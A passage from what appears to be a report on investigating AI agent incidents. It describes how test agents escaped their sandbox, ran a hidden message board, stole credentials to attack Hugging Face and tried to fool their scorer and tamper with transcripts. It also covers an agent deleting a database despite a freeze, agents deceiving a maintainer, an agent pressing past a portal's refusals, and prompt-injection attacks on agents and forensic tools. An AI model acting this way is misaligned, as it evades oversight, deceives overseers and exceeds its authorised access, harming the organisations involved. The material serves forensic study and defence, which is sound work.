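METR had a harder timing problem than either company. Its transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI told the investigators that reconstructing those was not feasible with the time and computing power available. METR devised a way to estimate the missing times and tested it against 20 tool calls whose exact times OpenAI had retrieved.

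METR considers the method reasonably well validated but warns that its graphs may contain small timing errors. Checking 20 calls can reveal a method that is usually wrong, but is too small a test to rule out occasional large errors. Even if OpenAI had picked the calls at random and all 20 estimates were close, up to about 14% of the remaining estimates could be badly off, the same limit that applies to 20 clean reruns.

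To reconstruct how the agents worked together, METR relied less on clocks and traced messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them. If one agent posted a technique and another read the post before using it, the order is clear even if both estimated times are off by several minutes.

### How the two investigations met on 20 July

OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated separately until 20 July. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the public disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion affected its data. When OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, nothing connected the alert with Hugging Face.

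OpenAI's responders traced a file from their own incident to the outside storage account that held the Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face recognised two of those credentials as ones its attacker had taken. It also told OpenAI that the storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server had appeared in its own investigation.

A shared credential is fairly weak evidence of a shared culprit, because two attackers can use the same stolen credential. OpenAI concludes in its report only that the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident. The storage account is weak evidence for a similar reason, since the agents had got into it with a login that was already public. The hostname is stronger evidence because it belonged to an internal OpenAI server, which an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use. The agents also used the storage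 account from 9 to 13 July, the same days that Hugging Face's timeline covers. Together, these matches make coincidence unlikely.

The companies connected their investigations by comparing identifiers, so they did not have to align their clocks first. Others could compare live credentials without revealing them by exchanging digests, as long as the credentials are too long and random to guess.

### Why the accounts start and count differently

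| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Logs from the outside sandbox and its own platform | Internal records, mostly not named for each entry | About 1,300 transcripts and the main message board |
| Period | 9 to 13 July | 20 April to 20 July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Unit | Recovered action | Key event | Message or file; agent |
| Count | 17,613 | 69 | Over 70,000 messages and files; about 1,200 agents |

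These counts are compatible because each measures something different. Hugging Face started its count at the beginning of its recovered logs. OpenAI could look back to the first misuse of its own server, but it listed only milestones. METR worked within dates OpenAI set.

Hugging Face's summary also refers to "the agent", while METR counts roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack. From the outside, many agents that share one sandbox and one set of stolen credentials can look like a single intruder. Some of the repeated actions that puzzled Hugging Face's responders may have come from different agents, because OpenAI reports that agents in separate tests reproduced each other's steps. The 17,613 actions average about 25 per agent. That is very few for agents whose transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, so most of what they did must have happened elsewhere or left no log that Hugging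 Face could recover.

Agreement between the accounts is weaker evidence if one of them drew on another. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account, and Hugging Face cites OpenAI's blog post for how the agents escaped from the test environment, so the two companies' agreement about the escape is not independent confirmation. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the scope of the investigation.

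The agreement between Hugging Face's and OpenAI's records about the pace of the attack is better evidence, because the records come from different machines. Hugging Face's daily counts peaked on 11 July and fell by half the next day. The number of messages on OpenAI's server also peaked on 11 July, and METR found that many agents stopped at about the start of 12 July, for reasons it could not establish.

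A further record may come from outside both companies. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that a threat-intelligence team catalogued 544 objects in two public repositories where the agents had stored material, and retrieved 510 of them. The team's platform has upload times from 17:01:52 UTC on 11 July to 01:38:36 on 12 July. These offer a separate check on the companies' clocks for the busiest part of the attack only if the platform recorded them itself, because times copied from the repositories' history would be Hugging Face's own.

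The accounts differ most on motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the solutions to their tests. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both explanations fit the same actions, so investigators could not have chosen between them using a timeline built only from commands and server logs.

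## Using language models to examine agent records

Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts of the July 2026 attack, many of them millions of tokens long. If they averaged three million tokens, or a little over two million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read each one and almost a century of full-time work to read them all. The investigators had six days on site, so they had a language model do most of the reading. Hugging Face had already done the same with its log of more than 17,000 events.

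### Two investigations that relied on models

Hugging Face used a model that sorts security alerts, which helped expose the intrusion, and then used analysis agents to examine the attacker's log. According to Hugging Face, the log analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face's responders first tried commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. METR and Redwood ran into similar filters when they began using GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI, and OpenAI then gave them access without the filters. Few outside examiners could count on such access. Hugging Face advises having a suitable model ready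 before an incident.

Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for the analysis. METR is much more open about the problems with its own analysis. Its analysis agents, many of which directed subagents, looked for patterns and picked out passages for the investigators to read. OpenAI eventually let the agents process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to process 1,300 transcripts of three million tokens each in about ten minutes. But the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators found it hard to follow and could check only part of it.

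One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for falsified tool calls found 96 affected transcripts but missed several others that the investigators identified, so METR's figure of roughly 7% is probably too low. The results also depended on the search criteria. A search for agents interested in tampering with their transcripts found at least 20%, while earlier, looser searches, which also counted some other ways of cheating the scorer, gave about 50%.

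More subtly, the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

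### A model that examined its own conduct

GPT-5.6 Sol ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators were relying on a model that had taken part to describe what the agents had done. It also had a record of cooperating with other agents in activity that it recognized as out of bounds. METR itself raises this objection, and adds that reading the transcripts might have made the model more likely to favor the agents in them.

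The investigators reply that they noticed no specific case of the model lying, but they are not confident they would have detected one. They argue that nobody could have done a comparable investigation in the time available without AI. They accept that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors. They are also less sure of their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones.

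This is a good defence of using a model, but it does less to justify the choice of this one. An open model from another developer, running on OpenAI's machines, could have reread a sample of the transcripts without the same conflict of interest. That would have been only a partial check, because models from different companies can make the same mistake.

### The study of evidence binding

Yun and colleagues measured one such mistake in October 2026. They tested whether models that read an agent's records claim only what those records establish. The study concerns evidence binding, a preserved link between an identifier or claim and the exact record it refers to.

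The records came from saved runs of AgentDojo's simulated bank. Before each tool call, the agent had been asked to explain its action and list the identifiers of the inputs it relied on. From 96 runs, a fixed rule selected one action and one value in each, such as an account number or a date. The rule found something suitable in 64 runs, and these became the test cases. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered three questions about each case:

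1. Does the value appear in the user's own request?
2. Which earlier outside records contain it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite?

In the bill payment described earlier, the result of reading the bill is saved at the address act-01.result, and the agent cites its source as "in-3". Both versions of the evidence contain the tool log and the agent's explanation, but only one contains the table showing that "in-3" means act-01.result.

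The first question has no answer in either version, because the researchers withheld the user's request. The second is easy, because the account number is visible in act-01.result. For the third, let *H* be the set of earlier records that contain the value, *B* the identifiers the agent cited, and *m* the table that turns an identifier into a record. The answer is the set of records that appear in both *H* and *m*(*B*):

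*J* = *H* ∩ *m*(*B*)

Here *H* contains only act-01.result, *B* contains only in-3, and *m*(in-3) is act-01.result, so *J* is act-01.result. Without the table, *m* is unknown and a careful reader should answer that the evidence is insufficient. Sonnet named the bill in both versions. The study's four measures score that answer, and the abstention it should have given, as follows:

| Measure | What it asks | Names the bill, no table | Names the bill, with table | Abstains, no table |
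|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the full record | Does the answer match the complete saved record? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grounded correctness | Is this the answer that the supplied evidence justifies? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supported definite finding | Is the answer grounded, and more than an abstention? | No | Yes | No |
| Unsupported assertion | Does the answer claim something the supplied evidence cannot establish? | Yes | No | No |

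### What the two readers did

In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could answer the third question without the table. The readers could say that the evidence was insufficient, but they seldom did:

| Reader | Table supplied | Justified abstentions | Supported findings | Unsupported assertions | Unsupported but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
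| Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

With the table, Luna's other two answers were wrong without asserting anything unsupported.

Sonnet erred by treating the likely source as the cited one. It could find text, since it answered the second question correctly in all 64 cases without the table.

Being right 22 times out of 26 is not good enough for an investigator, because nothing in the answers distinguishes the 22 from the other four. Luna was right in only 12 of 21. A reader that guesses the plausible source will also be wrong when an agent has cited an implausible one, which could be what the investigator most needs to know. Yun and colleagues designed an attack to make agents cite a harmless record instead of the real source, but it never reached an agent in any of the 214 runs assigned to it, so nobody knows how accurate the readers would have been.

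Sonnet's answers agreed with the full record in 46 of the 64 cases without the table and 49 with it, while its grounded answers rose from 26 to 49. Most of the improvement was in answers that Sonnet had previously guessed correctly and could now support with evidence. Scoring only agreement with the full record would have missed this.

The agent's explanation seems to have led the readers to guess. In an earlier comparison, neither reader made any unsupported claims about citations when it had only the tool log. When the researchers added the explanation without the table, Luna made 27 and Sonnet 28. The explanation also did not help the readers find values. Luna's score on the second question fell from 60 to 55 out of 64, and Sonnet's from 64 to 63.

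Using a second model to check the first is a weak safeguard. Without the table, both models gave the same unsupported but true answer in 11 cases, so an investigator who accepted any answer they agreed on would have accepted all 11. Neither model was better throughout. Luna wrongly claimed to know what was in the missing user request nine times, while Sonnet never did.

Given the same evidence without the table, the simple matching program gave 36 definite answers and correctly abstained in 28 cases. With the table, it answered all 64 correctly. It named a source in 24 cases, reported in 22 that no cited record contained the value, and reported in 18 that the agent had recorded no citation. The perfect score is unsurprising because the researchers also computed the reference answers by matching and lookup, but it shows that these questions did not need a language model.

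Even with the table, each reader gave 15 ungrounded answers out of 64. In the 36 cases that did not require the table, Luna did slightly worse with it than without it. Replacing the identifiers with meaningless labels reduced Luna's unsupported assertions from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26.

The study is also small, with all its cases drawn from 13 tasks in one simulated bank. With each task weighted equally, the table raised Sonnet's share of grounded answers by about 32 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 51) and Luna's by 14 points (95% interval just above zero to 30). The researchers designed the comparison after seeing unsupported answers in the earlier one. They removed the table on purpose, so the results don't show how often real investigations lack it. The study didn't test human investigators, who may well make the same guesses.

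### Checking a model's findings

Other people must be able to check a forensic finding against the evidence, which they can't do with a guess, even a correct one. An examiner can still use a model to suggest where to look, then establish each point by other means.

Examiners should run a query whenever one can answer the question. For example, if a model's output suggests that an assistant took a stranger's email address from a memory file, a text search can establish whether the address was in that file before the assistant emailed the stranger. Models are more useful for work that is hard to do with a query, such as interpreting jargon that the agents improvised.

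Every claim in the model's output should include the address of the record that supports it, and software should open that record and test the claim against it. Checking only that the record exists is not enough. Yun and colleagues counted 58 wrong answers in the two conditions with a table. None named a record that did not exist, but 26 named one record too many.

The output also needs an "unresolved" option, separate from "no such record" and "the agent gave no source". Allowing the model to abstain is not enough, since Sonnet did so in only two of 28 cases. If the identifier table is missing, the software should mark the citation as unresolved regardless of what the model writes. The examiner should note which version of the evidence the model received, since a later export may contain the missing link.

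People then need to check a random sample of what remains. Suppose a model makes 2,000 claims and an examiner checks 100 of them without finding an error. Up to about 3% of the claims, or 60, could still be wrong. Checking claims does not reveal what the model overlooked, so the examiner should also read randomly chosen stretches of transcript that the model did not mention.

Examiners should keep their prompts and the model's replies, because the other side may ask for them. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) reports that a US magistrate judge in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* ordered the disclosure of an expert's AI prompts as part of her methodology. The order was on hold in early December, pending review by the district judge. In a Texas case, an engineer serving as 3M's expert handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during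 his deposition, although the court did not compel him to. The history included a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault." An examiner would have as much trouble explaining a prompt that asked a model to show that an agent was hijacked.

### Proposed Rule 707

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. An expert who relies on a model has to meet that standard. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the rule does not clearly apply when a party offers AI output without an expert, for instance through a witness who "pressed the button" but does not know how the system works. Similarly, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) that no rule squarely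 stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standards to such output. It would probably matter more for a model's analysis of an agent's log than for the log itself. A model's conclusion that a hostile document caused the agent to call the email tool would be an expert opinion if a person gave it, whereas the harness's record that the agent made the call at nine o'clock is not one.

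The committee published the proposal in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice feared that the rule would cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department opposed the rule outright and predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation." Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

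In May 2026, the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now and revised the draft. The new text refers to "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side, and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The draft note to judges also suggests asking what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A certificate under Rule 902(13) would not be enough.

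Yun and colleagues' results show why a court would need to ask how a validation test counted errors. Without the table, Sonnet would have scored 46 out of 64 on a test that measured only agreement with the full record, although the evidence justified only 26 of its answers.

The rule is not in force. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the committee heard from expert panels in Boston on 15 October 2026, and that panellists struggled to separate "AI-generated" evidence from the ordinary use of software. Bellin writes that the proposal did not survive public comment, though the committee says a revised draft is under study. Still, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, and the revised draft would need another round of public comment before the committee could advance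 it.

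## When instructions and data share one channel

An AI agent's model receives instructions and data together, so a sentence in an invoice can change what the agent does. Investigators may therefore need to study the invoice's wording to explain why the agent paid it, which they rarely need to do with ordinary software. If somebody has tampered with an ordinary program, investigators can look for the malicious code as a file, a running process or a signature (a pattern of bytes known from earlier attacks), but with an agent there may be no malicious code to find.

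### Why the usual fix doesn't work

Engineers have solved this problem in other systems by separating commands from content. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so callers could interfere with the signals by whistling. A standard from the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel. Similarly, on a badly written website, an attacker can type a database command into a form and the database will run it. A parameterised query prevents this by passing the input separately from the command, so the database never treats the input as a command.

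In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C explains that language models do not separate instructions from data, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, which is why prompt injection works. In the article's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve the applicant for an interview. Developers can label outside text as data, which makes the attack harder, but the model may still follow instructions in that text. David C thinks it may never be possible to prevent the attack completely, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI has written much the same.

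It is better for an examiner to start from the harmful action and read everything that was in the context before it than to rely on a list of suspicious phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. *AttriGuard* (2026) gives an example that contains no obvious injection wording and got past a detector called PromptArmor.

### Preserving the text the agent received

Suppose an employee asks an accounts agent to check a supplier's March invoices against the purchase orders. One invoice, on the supplier's website, includes a sentence asking for immediate payment of £4,800 to a new account. The agent pays, although the employee didn't ask it to pay anything. A week later, the examiner opens the same page and finds the supplier's usual account number, but not the sentence asking for payment.

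Somebody may have edited the page since the agent read it, or the website may have sent the agent a different version than it sends to a browser, so the examiner needs the exact text the agent received. The URL shows only where the agent looked, and a digest can only confirm a copy that someone already has.

An exact copy of the page from that minute might not be enough, because software often changes a page before the model reads it. In Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, the web tool by default passes the page to a second agent, which answers a question about it, so the full page never enters the main agent's context. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a version in which the model can write code to filter a page before the text reaches the context. The original page and the filtered text will have different digests even if nobody has tampered with either.

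The examiner should therefore preserve both the original file and the text that reached the model. The original helps establish who wrote the sentence. Comparing the two can also reveal text that a person viewing the invoice on screen would not have seen.

The outside text to preserve includes tool descriptions as well as web pages and documents. Ezell and colleagues point out that a tool's description can contain a prompt injection. They recommend that developers keep any usage instructions they gave the agent, and that incident reports link to archived versions of public documentation from the time of the incident.

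For each piece of text, the examiner also needs to know how it reached the model:

| Field | Invoice example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Full address of the supplier's page | Shows who could have written the text |
| Channel | Result of the web tool, call c7 | Separates the supplier's words from the user's |
| Time | 10:02:14 UTC on 10 March | Shows whether the text came before the payment |
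| Position | Message 9 of 14 in the request to the model | Shows what else the model had, and in what order |

Exporting a transcript can easily remove the record of which channel each piece of text came through. If a script converts the transcript to plain text without labels, the export no longer shows whether "please pay £4,800 today" came from the invoice, which would suggest an attack, or from the employee, in which case it may be a valid authorisation.

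### Existence, delivery, presence and influence

It is tempting to conclude that the invoice caused the payment because the sentence was on the page. That conclusion combines four separate facts, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Fact | Evidence in the invoice case | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the sentence was on the page | The supplier's web records, or an archived copy from 10 March | Whether the agent received it |
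| Delivery: the agent received the sentence | The saved result of call c7 | Whether it was still in the context when the agent chose to pay |
| Presence: the sentence was in the context at the decisive step | The complete request to the model for that step | Whether it made any difference |
| Influence: the sentence changed what the agent did | A comparison of the agent's behaviour with and without it | What the original run would have done without it |

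A complete record of the request for the decisive step can establish both presence and delivery. It doesn't fully establish existence, because a faulty or compromised tool could have added the sentence after fetching the page.

Establishing what was in the model's context is harder when the provider edits it. If a developer turns on Anthropic's tool-result clearing, the server by default starts removing results, oldest first, once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and keeps the three most recent. Suppose the invoice was the second of 11 tool results, and the API response shows that the server cleared eight. Those were results 1 to 8, including the invoice. The examiner can work this out only if the harness saved that part of the response. The examiner also needs the clearing settings, because a developer can exempt particular tools.

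The invoice may have influenced the payment even if the server had already cleared it from the context. The agent could have written "next, pay £4,800 to the new account" in an earlier message, which would stay in the context. It could also have copied the request into a memory file and read it again days later. The decisive step is therefore when the agent first proposed the payment, which may be well before it made the payment.

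### Why influence needs more than a log

An agent can receive a hostile instruction and ignore it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a deceptive email that worked against ChatGPT in 50% of tests. The rate can be much lower. In the main tests by Yun and colleagues, hostile text reached the agent in 378 runs, and the two groups that included these runs had 18 incidents. Another five incidents occurred in groups where no hostile text reached any agent, so an incident that follows hostile text is not always a result of it. The researchers could not classify 277 of the 694 runs, so the true numbers may be higher.

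Logs can still provide strong circumstantial evidence. If the new account number appears only in the invoice, the agent almost certainly got it there, unless it had another source that nobody saved.

That doesn't establish why the agent paid. An agent asked to pay an invoice should take the account number from it, but here the user had only asked the agent to check the invoice. The agent may have followed the sentence as an order, in which case the supplier's page changed its task. Or it may have misunderstood its task and looked up where to send the money, in which case it might have paid an honest invoice too.

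To distinguish these explanations, somebody has to test what the agent does without the sentence. One way is to rerun the step many times with and without it. Another is to calculate how likely the model was to produce the payment call. *AttnTrace* (2025) treats this kind of tracing as post-attack forensic analysis, in which the investigator looks for the texts responsible for an output. *TracLLM* (2025) describes a simple measure called leave-one-out. If *O* is the output, *C* the whole context and *t* one text in it, the score of *t* is

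P(*O* | *C*) − P(*O* | *C* without *t*)

This measure can fail when two texts contain the same request. Suppose the supplier's covering email repeats the sentence from the invoice:

| Text supplied to the model | Probability of the payment call |
|---|---|
| Everything | 90% |
| Everything except the invoice | 88% |
| Everything except the email | 89% |
| Everything except both | 1% |

Removing both the invoice and the email lowers the probability by 89 percentage points. Removing only the invoice lowers it by 2 points, and removing only the email lowers it by 1, because the remaining text still contains the request. The examiner should therefore remove every copy of the request together. *TracLLM* also describes the opposite measure, which supplies each text alone. That would give both copies a high score, but it could miss a text that matters only in combination with another.

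Both measures require the model's probabilities for a chosen output. An examiner can usually get these from an open model, but with a hosted model may have to rerun it many times and count how often the output appears.

A Business News This Week article promoting a Check Point security product proposes a "chain of custody" for context that records, among other things, each item's origin and influence. The harness can log origin automatically, but influence has to be inferred, so that entry would contain somebody's analysis or the agent's own explanation. In the invoice case, a careful report would state that the sentence was in the context when the agent proposed the payment, that the account number appears in no other saved record, and that nobody has yet tested whether the sentence caused the payment.

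### Evidence that can instruct the examiner's model

The supplier's sentence remains in the transcript after the incident, so an examiner who gives the transcript to a language model is giving it text that may already have misled one agent. If seized evidence contains the words "this file is irrelevant", the model may treat them as an order to leave the file out, whereas a person would treat them as a claim to check.

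Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) tested this risk in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, using disk images with synthetic evidence. They connected small open models to Autopsy, a widely used forensic program, and planted misleading notes among the files. In one run, the model reported that the evidence contained no photographs of rhinoceroses, although it contained two. In another, it wrote a false warning about the evidence to the examiner's workstation. In a third, it contacted an outside server, which in a real case could alert the suspect. The model did this after considering that the note might be an attack, so an examiner can't rely on the model's suspicion as a safeguard.

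These were single demonstrations, so they don't give a success rate. In broader testing, the models often didn't open the planted note, and larger models followed it less often. Breitinger and colleagues have not yet tested large commercial models.

Several precautions limit the damage:

- Give the model a read-only copy of the evidence, and let it write only to one folder for the case.
- Disconnect the workstation from the network, or allow only the connections it needs.
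- Mark everything from the evidence as untrusted data. Breitinger and colleagues cite tests in which marking reduced successful attacks from over 50% to below 2%, although an attacker who knows the marking scheme may be able to imitate it.
- Before processing the evidence, test whether the setup follows a harmless planted instruction.
- Keep the suspicious text in the preserved original, and warn the next examiner about it in the custody record.

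Asking the examiner to approve each action is only a partial safeguard, because a tired examiner can click "allow all". Permissions also protect only the workstation, so a model that can't write files or reach the network can still draw a false conclusion from what it reads.

Detectors that look for instructions can miss false statements, because a false statement need not contain an instruction. False statements don't always mislead models, however. Breitinger and colleagues cite a test in which comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. The best way to check a statement is to compare it with the underlying evidence. In the rhinoceros test, the model could not see the photographs because its connection to Autopsy gave it only text. When the researchers supplied the images, one of the two models they tried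 identified the contradiction.

### Is this just social engineering?

People also act on deceptive messages, and companies paid false invoices long before they had agents. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection a type of social engineering, the practice of manipulating people into giving up money or information. On this view, fraud investigators already have the methods they need.

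OpenAI reports that the most effective attacks now resemble plausible business messages more than blunt commands. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and will sometimes deal with customers who lie. Because nobody can spot every lie, a sensible employer limits the size of the refunds.

Much of a fraud investigation carries over. In the invoice case, the examiner should still find out who owns the new account, who could edit the supplier's page, and why a £4,800 payment needed no approval. Fraud law also separates delivery from influence, since a victim who sues usually has to show that they relied on the false statement as well as received it.

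But The Decoder has called the comparison misleading, and it does fail when the investigator examines the victim rather than the attacker. Investigators often judge a message by whether a reasonable employee would have believed it. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* argues that people have several layers of defence, including a reflex to stop when something feels wrong, while language models can be manipulated by flattery or false urgency that would not fool a child. An examiner who rules out a sentence because it is crude or absurd could therefore miss the cause of the incident.

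The evidence also differs. An employee can testify about what they believed when they made the payment, whereas an agent's later explanation is new output. But an investigator can present the same invoice to a copy of the agent hundreds of times, which is impossible with an employee who now knows about the fraud. Attackers can also use repeated trials to refine a text on their own copy of a commercial product before using it against other customers, so an examiner who finds a successful text should search for it in the records of other agents.

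Finally, an agent can follow the wrong text even when no one has tried to deceive it. A setup guide may correctly tell a human reader to delete an old branch of code, and an agent asked only to summarise the guide may delete the branch. In such a case, the examiner should ask why an agent reading outside documents had permission to delete anything, rather than look for a culprit who planted the text.

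## When the agent acts with legitimate credentials

An agent that deletes a branch it had permission to delete leaves almost none of the signs that investigators look for after a break-in. It belongs to the company whose data it destroys, logs in with a valid credential, and runs an ordinary command. Much of intrusion forensics relies on finding traces of an outsider, unauthorized access, or unusual commands.

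### Four premises that can fail

An investigation of a break-in usually starts from these premises:

1. An outsider caused the incident.
2. The outsider had no permission to enter.
3. The intruder left indicators of compromise, which are traces that don't belong on the system, such as an unknown program or a new administrator account.
4. Any account involved leads to a person, either its owner or whoever stole it.

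When an agent misuses access that its owner gave it, the first two premises are false. Craig Porter of the research firm Gartner warns in TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* that "there may be no attacker here." He predicts that internal causes will account for at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions. This figure is a poor guide to how often agents go wrong, because the article gives no data for it and it also covers employees who share too much with a chatbot.

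The third premise fails only in part. Valid logins and routine commands don't stand out individually, but their number or timing might. The fourth fails because the account traces back to the agent's owner, who may have known nothing about the action.

OpenAI's agents had legitimate credentials when they started the message board they used before the Hugging Face attack. On 12 May 2026, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note on Artifactory, the internal package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for downloading software packages. It says they built the board with those credentials and without exploiting any vulnerability.

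A search for indicators of compromise would have found a valid account writing small files to a server that the agents needed for their work, and only the content of the files was strange. Infosecurity Magazine, a trade publication, writes that the agents exploited vulnerabilities to set up their channel, as one would expect in a break-in. According to OpenAI's report, the channel came first, and by 26 May information from the board had helped agents find a vulnerability that gave them internet access.

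### An alert from an approved test

Around 26 May, a team inside OpenAI observed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. OpenAI's report doesn't describe what the team did next. On 27 June, the monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a search for open network services that often precedes an intrusion. Responders traced the alert to a hacking test and let the test continue.

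OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. They may have expected a hacking test to produce activity that looks like hacking. Tracing the sweep to the test established where it came from, but not whether the test's rules allowed it. The day before, agents in such a test had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. Comparing the server's accounts with the list of people entitled to administer it might have exposed those accounts. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found evidence of an unauthorised account.

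Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Part of the problem was that the evidence was scattered among different people. One team saw the board in May and responders saw it in June, but in early July the leaders of incident response still did not know it existed.

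### Access, authority and intent

An access log normally establishes only access, not authority or intent. Access is what a credential permits. Authority is what the agent's principal, the person or organisation it works for, allowed it to do with that access. Intent is what somebody meant to bring about.

Suppose a company's reporting agent has a credential that can read and delete customer records, and the database log contains this line:

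```
14:02:11  reporting-agent  DELETE  customers/archive-2019  allowed
```

Here "allowed" means that the credential's permissions covered the request. The line would be the same after any of these instructions from the manager:

| Instruction | Did the agent have authority? |
|---|---|
| "Delete the 2019 archive." | Yes |
| "Free up some space in the database." | Unclear |
| "Summarise the 2019 archive. Change nothing." | No |

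To establish authority, the examiner needs the instruction, any standing rules and any approval. Even the first instruction doesn't show the manager's motive, which may have been to save space or to destroy evidence of a fraud. To determine the motive, the examiner would look at the manager's other messages and what was in the archive.

An agent's credentials can still work after a user has told it not to act. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, wrote on X that Replit's coding agent had deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had been using the agent to build an application, and before the deletion he had declared a freeze and told it not to change anything without his permission. Lemkin was the injured customer, but Replit's chief executive publicly confirmed the deletion. The freeze existed only as text in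 the conversation, and the agent still had access to the database. A database log could therefore have shown a permitted command from the expected agent, while the evidence that Lemkin had forbidden it was in the transcript.

Sometimes nobody has written down the limits of the agent's authority. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. A human reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

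AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and no agent had escaped from its sandbox. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes AISI's technical report as acknowledging that nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. Reviewers had to infer the limits from the purpose of the exercise, which was to solve a challenge on a simulated network. Deceiving a stranger is plainly outside that purpose, but asking a question on a public forum would be harder to classify. A count like AISI's therefore depends partly on how reviewers classify such cases.

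### Permission from the wrong party

An operator can also authorise a task without having the right to authorise every way of doing it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public files from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

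The agent used no issued credential. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, in an email that the model had needed no private account or password. OpenAI could authorise the research, but only the agency could authorise access to its files. An examiner who read only the task description would find a legitimate assignment. The portal's responses are better evidence of the limits on the agent's access. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying there were blocks "telling the AI agent, 'no'". If the transcript contains those refusals, it also shows what the agent did after each one.

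Refused requests matter even when the agent obtains nothing. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent's contact with three other sites, including the institute's, as apparently "entirely normal" because the agent had accessed only public information. The documents released in November mention the failed attempt to get non-public data. Both accounts can be accurate, since a failed attempt retrieves no data. An examiner who reviewed only successful downloads would miss the attempt.

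### Whose intent?

In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend." That statement describes the company's intent, but not what the agent was trying to do or whether it recognized the refusals as limits.

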